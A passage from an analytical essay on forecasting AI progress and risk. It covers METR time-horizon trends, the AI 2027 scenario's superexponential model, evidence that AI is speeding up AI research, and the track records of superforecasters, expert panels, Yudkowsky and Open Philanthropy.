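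### Which line should a forecaster extend?

METR's January figures give three doubling times, depending on which models are included. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 665 days | March 2028 |
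| 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | July 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300 days | March 2027 |

The dates also depend on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was eight hours instead of 16, each date comes one doubling time later. In a list of the measure's limitations for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors still stands by its forecast of a month-long horizon in 2030, which extends the long-run trend. The top row gives 2028 because it starts from a model that was already well above that trend. To use the 2028 date, a forecaster has to believe that AI will stay this far ahead of the trend while progress returns to its old pace.

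Choosing the years also requires a theory of what has driven progress. Starting in 2019 means treating everything since GPT-2 as one process, while starting in 2024 means assuming that something changed around then. The obvious candidate is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model by trial and error and reward its successes. This theory best justifies the 89-day line, but it is also a reason not to extend the line very far. If horizons grew quickly because developers raised spending on this training from almost nothing, growth should slow once it takes up a large part of their budgets.

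Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that this sort of training might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. Estimates from a short window reflect a change like this sooner, but they rest on few models, and Farmer and Lafond's work on prices shows how quickly errors in a slope grow when the record is short.

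The choice of tasks also changes the slope of the trend. METR's January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people seem to matter less for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates the time for every task by the same factor, the line moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks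 to stronger people.

The statistician William Fithian raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which uses 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Models therefore passed through this easier range in the years when progress seemed to speed up. That can't fully explain the apparent speed-up, since horizons roughly tripled again in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

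### What AI 2027 added to the trend

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming in early 2027 and becoming far more capable than people within about a year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

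One of the group's models extended METR's line, but gave substantial weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then

time for *n* doublings = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This can never exceed 10*D*. If *D* is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The next table shows what happens with other percentages.

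| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months | 40 months | never |
| 5% | 11.4 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 10.3 months | 21 months | 27 months |

After three doublings, the 0% and 10% versions are about five weeks apart, while METR's usual error of a factor of two corresponds to four months of growth. A year of data therefore can't distinguish them, even though only the 10% version ever reaches an infinite horizon, in just over three years.

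In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One complaint was that the current horizon hardly affected the answer. In the 10% version, an AI with a one-hour horizon reaches about 1,000 hours after 26 months. Starting from one second instead would add only ten months, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would add almost four years. Another complaint was that the past data gave little support for the faster curve.

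Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the upward bend. An AI that could do everything people can could finish a task of any length a person could, so at some point its time horizon has to grow faster than any exponential. The METR author also thinks this is a good argument. But it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the 10% figure determines the forecast date.

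The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025 and pushed its forecast dates several years further into the future, then moved them earlier in 2026. The new model has the same weakness. The METR author notes that changing the parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the last can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The original forecast's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes that August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the line and couldn't see how any model would be eight times better by December. No model reached that level by then, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so the line was wrong by months rather than years.

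In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario expected an automated programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. A one-year error would be respectable for a forecast of this kind. But arrival on that date wouldn't settle whether the superexponential term was right, because an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time could pass through the same point.

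### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The scenario's later events depend on AI improving AI, the feedback loop Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 2008. The best evidence so far comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which METR published in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and included unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

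METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't properly examine the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

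The Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026), however, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR ruled out only a speed-up in training computation, so extra staff or experiments could still have contributed.

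Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model to include this feedback, divides it into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labor, that labor increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the last is a little stronger. He is more worried about the middle stage, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI labor can't fully replace it.

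Anthropic's employees provide a rough illustration. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, but suppose it is right for a fraction *f* of the work and AI doesn't speed up the rest at all. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 12)

For the company to double its overall speed, *f* must be about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% of the work instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as before. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over the remaining work or reduce the need for it.

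Davidson concludes that the doubling refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because research sped up without faster growth in computing. He adds that bottlenecks could still appear later. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he previously thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast.

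Others revised their forecasts more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the speed-up in AI R&D several months ahead of AI 2027, and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be smooth, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

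### What could bend the line downwards?

Training runs can't keep growing at their recent pace for very long. If the computation used in a run grows 3.6-fold a year, it grows about 2,200-fold in six years. Even if the price of computation falls by Cotra's factor of 1.3 a year, spending per run has to rise about 450-fold over that time, for example from $1 billion to $450 billion. Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computation, but some may work, or be discovered, only at larger scales.

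A shortage of suitable training data is another possible limit. Reinforcement learning has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. METR's November results fit this pattern, though a weakness in today's models may not last.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in the conclusion. Governments or companies could also slow progress deliberately. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for AI companies to do this, and several have supported him. Forecasters can't tell from trends in past horizons whether they will follow through.

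METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data lead to completely different estimates of the ceiling. A superexponential curve is hard to test for much the same reason.

### Does a longer horizon matter outside the test?

An AI with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks might not be able to do a month of someone's job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR compares the AI with a capable newcomer rather than an employee who knows the project. Horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. The METR author adds that some work isn't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 98% horizon at about one minute, although METR doesn't think its tasks can support estimates at such high success rates.

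Naam thinks the problem makes the usual charts misleading. From company data on real research work, he estimates an 80% horizon of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons forecast from METR's trend are more than 30 times longer, and he thinks the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some of the figures behind this argument. We can fit METR's curve to the tasks in it if we assume each task's length is in the middle of its group's range.

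| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to AI. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about reliability and that METR's trend is less misleading than he thinks. The 50% horizon is much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, but it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

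How reliable an AI needs to be depends on what is being forecast. A company replacing its accountants needs a reliable one. An AI that fails half the time could still speed up research if its work is quick to check, and an attacker trying to break into a network may need only one success. METR chose its tasks from software and AI research, so its measure is more relevant to AI improving AI than to the economy as a whole.

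Gregory Lewis, whose case for modesty came up earlier, doubts that any measure can show how fast AI is improving. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, but AI ability has no comparable unit. A small rise in a benchmark score could be a huge gain in ability or almost none. We can still rank models and forecast when one will pass a particular test, but a straight line on METR's chart doesn't establish that ability in general is growing exponentially.

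Extending current abilities can also make a forecast too cautious. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming and mathematics, the areas where AI later improved most. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recommends extending trends for tasks AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, he would reason from the human brain, which shows that they are possible and gives an idea of what they require.

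He thinks developers can already match a brain's computation and, for most tasks, its training data, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding one could take anywhere from 10³⁰ FLOP, which developers may have used so far, to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, the most that evolution could have used, with each factor of ten equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of these 15 factors of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thinks the chance should be higher because developers can use more computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

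The calculation doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, but it has the same problem as Cotra's anchors. The data don't justify treating each factor of ten as equally likely. If Erdil had put half of his probability on the first five factors of ten, the same growth in computation would have given a probability of 30% before he halved it.

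## Whose forecasts about AI have earned deference?

A forecaster who is uneasy about guesses like Erdil's can adopt someone else's forecast instead, but she has to decide whose. Several groups and individuals now have track records she can check.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most thorough attempt to produce forecasts that other people could defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams where they exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts.

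The institute couldn't reward anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100. For distant questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
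|---|---|---|---|---|
| the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, and had 11 people who were worried about AI discuss only that topic with 11 who weren't, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups still ended far apart.

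In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Ideal Bayesians wouldn't behave like this. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them.

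The superforecasters mostly accepted that human-level AI would arrive this century. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI could cheaply replace human labor by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because only some participants answered.) The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same technology, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

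Both groups are questionable authorities. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Some 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has worried about AI for years. Peter McCluskey, the reviewer of *Inadequate Equilibria*, took part as a superforecaster. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the usual hype. Another participant complained instead that the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

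Teams had 59 questions to discuss and little time for each. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few points that divided people, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

The forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave low probabilities of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the five best-scoring AI experts. But the score may partly measure how well someone knows the group. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

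Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as one in 50,000, instead of percentages. An institute researcher thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a small fraction of that effect would exceed the gap between the two groups.

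*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether he should defer to these results. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. His usual grounds for disagreeing with experts are that they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, and neither seemed to apply. But McCluskey's account made him think that many participants held objections he had already considered and rejected. He settled on 20–25%, which is about the arithmetic average of his 33% and the experts' 3% if theirs gets a third of the weight.

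He joked that he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to move towards each other. Their refusal is a real difficulty for a modest forecaster, because if she adopts the superforecasters' 0.38%, she defers to people who hardly changed their forecast after meeting informed people with a much higher one.

### The first results

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

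| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse every time. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so we count them as a single result, using the geometric mean of the ratios between the columns. This shifts the odds in the experts' favor by a factor of only about 2.8. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios would give a factor of about 65.

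The experts also predicted more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, but there this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These were not the same experts who forecast AI, so the shared pattern could be a coincidence. But specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and in AI that happened to be closer to the truth.

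Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue, and even the group median didn't beat the current-trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or rare events that didn't happen.

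The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on extinction, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose views to trust. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently on any of the long-term risks.

The questions had little chance of separating the camps, so this result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judging risk. On 45 shorter-run indicators, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky did when they looked for bets. A century without extinction would also be weak evidence. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.03.

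One question due in 2030 should be more informative. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.1. Either result would be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but someone could be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI kills people.

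### The expert panel

One criticism of the tournament was that its AI experts were few and oddly chosen. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a larger group of 339 experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute says they include 119 people who work on AI policy and 68 economists, most of them professors. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

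Most of the early forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) predicted much slower progress than leaders of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement among the experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Opinions can therefore range very widely around the panel's median, so someone who defers to it isn't deferring to a consensus.

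In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

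A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to the total that AI models had solved, which looks much less dramatic than a rise in the best score from 7% to 33%. But the panel was asked to forecast the best single score, and the median expert was wrong about that by about five years.

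The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

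The median expert also thought it would take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Starting from 1.5 hours, that takes about 2.4 doublings, or one every year and a half to two years, whereas horizons had been doubling every seven months or faster. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the slowdown would have had to begin almost at once. The superforecasters expected faster progress here than the experts did, and said 2028.

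Panelists in the same survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

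People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and in that case a 50% chance by 2050, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, which is only approximately right.)

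The panel's forecasts have been moving towards faster progress. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, members rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved because the superforecasters' average rose more.

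Some of the questions were also hard to interpret. A critic wrote in a 2025 post that the survey had a "major flaw" because panelists had to choose among three scenarios for 2030, and even the slowest described something close to AGI. Someone who expected much less progress could only choose "slow". The question also asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was sure that progress would be rapid, but expected a tenth of her colleagues to deny it, should have answered 90% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first treated such answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected it after readers complained.

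### Forecasting websites

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the forecasts into a figure that changes as people revise theirs. In the summer of 2022 its users gave about a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, they gave 15%. In May 2023 the institute asked some tournament participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

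Alexander applied the same proportional change to the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe, which would raise it from about 2% to 5%. He doubted they would accept the higher figure, because the news since 2022 had mainly been that AI might come sooner, and the superforecasters already expected it this century.

The group that revised its forecasts wasn't obviously the better one to defer to. Large revisions can mean that people are paying attention, or that their earlier numbers had little basis. Metaculus also attracts many people who already worry about AI, which probably makes its users better informed about AI progress and more inclined to expect disaster. Their accuracy about AI progress may not carry over to forecasts of disaster.

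Deferring to the best forecasters can give quite different answers about AI, depending on who picks them and from which track record. A commenter on the tournament announcement listed forecasters Alexander had singled out for doing well in his yearly forecasting contest. The list included Metaculus, a team called Samotsvety and Peter Wildeford, all of whom gave AI a higher chance of causing catastrophe than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this is a tiny sample from a community with shared views.

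### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Many people who worry about AI have deferred to one person, most often Yudkowsky, instead of a panel. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that they were giving his estimates of the risk too much weight, and went through Yudkowsky's old predictions to show why.

In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. A few years later he thought his own small team might soon build an AI more capable than people. Garfinkel noted that nobody had since built anything significant on the design Yudkowsky described at the time. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident in his 2008 debate with Hanson that a few programmers with a deep insight could build a world-conquering AI in a basement. He didn't think Hanson had done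 brilliantly in that debate either.

Garfinkel wanted people to stop giving Yudkowsky's opinions much more weight than those of the next dozen people they might defer to, and to allow for Yudkowsky's tendency to overestimate danger. He wasn't telling anyone to ignore him.

One critic replied that Yudkowsky had never said neural networks couldn't work, so their success didn't refute his early designs. Garfinkel accepted that he might have misread Yudkowsky's view of neural networks, but said the designs had still led nowhere. Another reply was that Yudkowsky had been almost alone when he began warning about AI, and that many researchers had since moved towards his views, including some at organizations that might not exist without him.

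Garfinkel answered with an analogy. Suppose someone had said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led most people to raise their estimates, though not nearly to 50%. The forecaster might have noticed something important, but that wouldn't make 50% a good estimate.

The arithmetic supports him. If the invasion multiplied everyone's odds by five, people who began at 1% should now be at about 5%, and the person who began at 50% should be at 83%. They have all responded correctly to the same news, yet their odds still differ by the same factor as before. So other researchers' movement towards Yudkowsky's view may show that he was right about which question to study, but it gives little support to his figure.

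Garfinkel chose his examples himself, which weakens his evidence. When 1a3orn scored every clear claim from the 2008 debate, the result was much closer. Yudkowsky also gave the Olympiad gold a 16% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. And a forecast he made about nanotechnology at 20 is weak evidence of how he reasons in his forties. His early record still matters for how much to trust his unexplained judgment, because both his old and new forecasts came from theories that few others had checked. Readers who can judge his arguments directly need this record much less.

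### The quarrel over Open Philanthropy

Institutions can attract deference too, especially when they hand out money. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford of reaching late AI timelines and low estimates of risk through invalid reasoning. He said these estimates then controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. His main examples were Cotra's report and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He also said staff had told him in person that such views would affect whether his own institute got grants.

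As evidence against this, he asked for an example of someone who, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, expected AI within 30 years, put the chance of ruin above 10%, and had either real power over substantial funding or the organization's reputation behind them. He did not count internal debate or a concession that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would go down within the week.

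Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on existential risk, answered the part about Oxford. His own median in 2017 had been 15 years away, and his book put the existential risk from AI at 10%. That year he had also asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for when AGI would arrive. They didn't see one another's curves while drawing them. The eight medians he could report were

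2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

The middle value is 2034, only 17 years ahead at the time. Ord thinks these dates have held up well.

This is good evidence about what people at Oxford believed. Ord was reading from the original answers, and 2034 is well within Yudkowsky's 30 years. The accuracy of the dates is harder to judge. The earliest has passed without AGI, and the rest look good mainly because they match what many people expect now. The eight people also worked at one institute and presumably talked to each other, so they count for fewer than eight independent opinions. They also didn't decide how Open Philanthropy gave out its money.

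The evidence from people closer to Open Philanthropy is mixed. Someone familiar with its grants replied that many staff had put the risk above 10% and expected AI within 30 years. The same person said most of the AI safety funding was aimed at worlds where AI came soon, because these staff thought money did more good there. Tom Davidson's report on how AI could speed up its own development came out two months after ChatGPT, but a colleague who worked on it says the basic model already existed in December 2021, so Open Philanthropy hadn't waited for ChatGPT before taking short timelines seriously. Another person recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared drawing attention to AI's importance.

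If the recollection about 2018 is accurate, it supports Yudkowsky's case as much as his opponents'. It suggests that people near the organization expected earlier dates than the published median of about 2050, so an outsider who deferred to that median would have been deferring to only part of what those people believed.

A senior member of the organization's staff gave a different reason for the gap between private belief and official estimate. Since 2010, his independent impression had been that if anyone built superintelligence under conditions like today's, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered. His all-things-considered credence was lower, often below 50%, because he also considered reference classes and other people's opinions. He thinks this is his main difference from Yudkowsky, who suspects people who make such adjustments of softening their views to stay respectable.

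This is the modest procedure that Lewis recommends, except that Lewis wants people to publish the independent impression. Where a funder publishes only the combined figure, people who hope for its grants can't tell how much of it is deference. They may move their own forecasts towards that figure, and the funder may later take their agreement as support for it. Yudkowsky believes something like this happened. He cites a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for changing its mind about AI, and says all the money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. That result would fit his account, but it could also be explained by a shortage of good essays arguing for earlier dates or higher risk.

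Several people asked the same question about Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In December 2022 he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long" from there, and that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to reach kindergarten, which puts the danger around 2028. If AI takes much longer, those remarks will look worse than Cotra's forecast of 2050. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly said nobody knew, and that saying so is better than giving a wrong number.

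He is right that a bad number can do more harm than none, especially with an institution's name on it. But a funder has to choose between research that may be useful in five years and research that needs 20, and any choice assumes something about when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's report at least let others see its assumptions and change them. Around that time, Daniel Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet, replaced the parameters he thought were wrong, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people choose the parameters to suit their intuitions, but Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his intuitions.

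### Correcting for a known error

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress in the tournament, and the expert panel did so again in 2025 and 2026. Forecasters also greatly underestimated progress in a separate set of forecasts commissioned by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The superforecasters' worst miss was on cost. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024 and $100 million by 2030. According to a leak soon afterward, GPT-4 cost $63 million to train. Cotra's report, by contrast, had predicted a $1 billion run in 2025.

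When we know which way someone's forecasts will be wrong, we should adjust them, but it is hard to know by how much. On LiveCodeBench Pro, progress that the median expert expected to take five years took a few weeks. If the panel were wrong about AGI by the same factor, AGI would already be here. If we only halve the panel's 24-year wait, the median moves from 2050 to 2038. We can't use the missed benchmark forecasts to choose between these corrections, because a model can do well on a programming test long before it can do every office job.

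People also learn from their mistakes, and once they have, correcting for their old errors makes their forecasts worse. In a survey at the end of 2024, people forecast how AI would do in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Raising all these forecasts to correct for past underestimates would have improved the revenue forecasts but made the benchmark forecasts worse.

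The people who answered that survey probably followed AI more closely than the institute's panel did, which may be why they had already adjusted. So a correction should apply only to a particular group and kind of question, and only while that group keeps making the error. By that standard, there is a reasonable case for expecting higher benchmark scores than the institute's median expert does. The case for moving the panel's AGI date is weaker, and how far to move it is mostly guesswork.

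The case is weaker still for risk. Treating AGI by 2070 as certain corrects the superforecasters' timelines as far as possible, but it raises their median chance of extinction by 2100 only from 0.225% to 1%, according to their own answers. That is still half of what the AI experts had said without assuming AGI. Raising the superforecasters' estimate further would require evidence that they are wrong about what advanced AI would do, which no benchmark in the tournament tested. Garfinkel's proposed discount for Yudkowsky has a similar limit. The failed nanotechnology forecast is a reason to lower Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk, but it gives no basis for choosing between 80% and 8%.

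## How does the choice of method change estimates of existential risk from AI?

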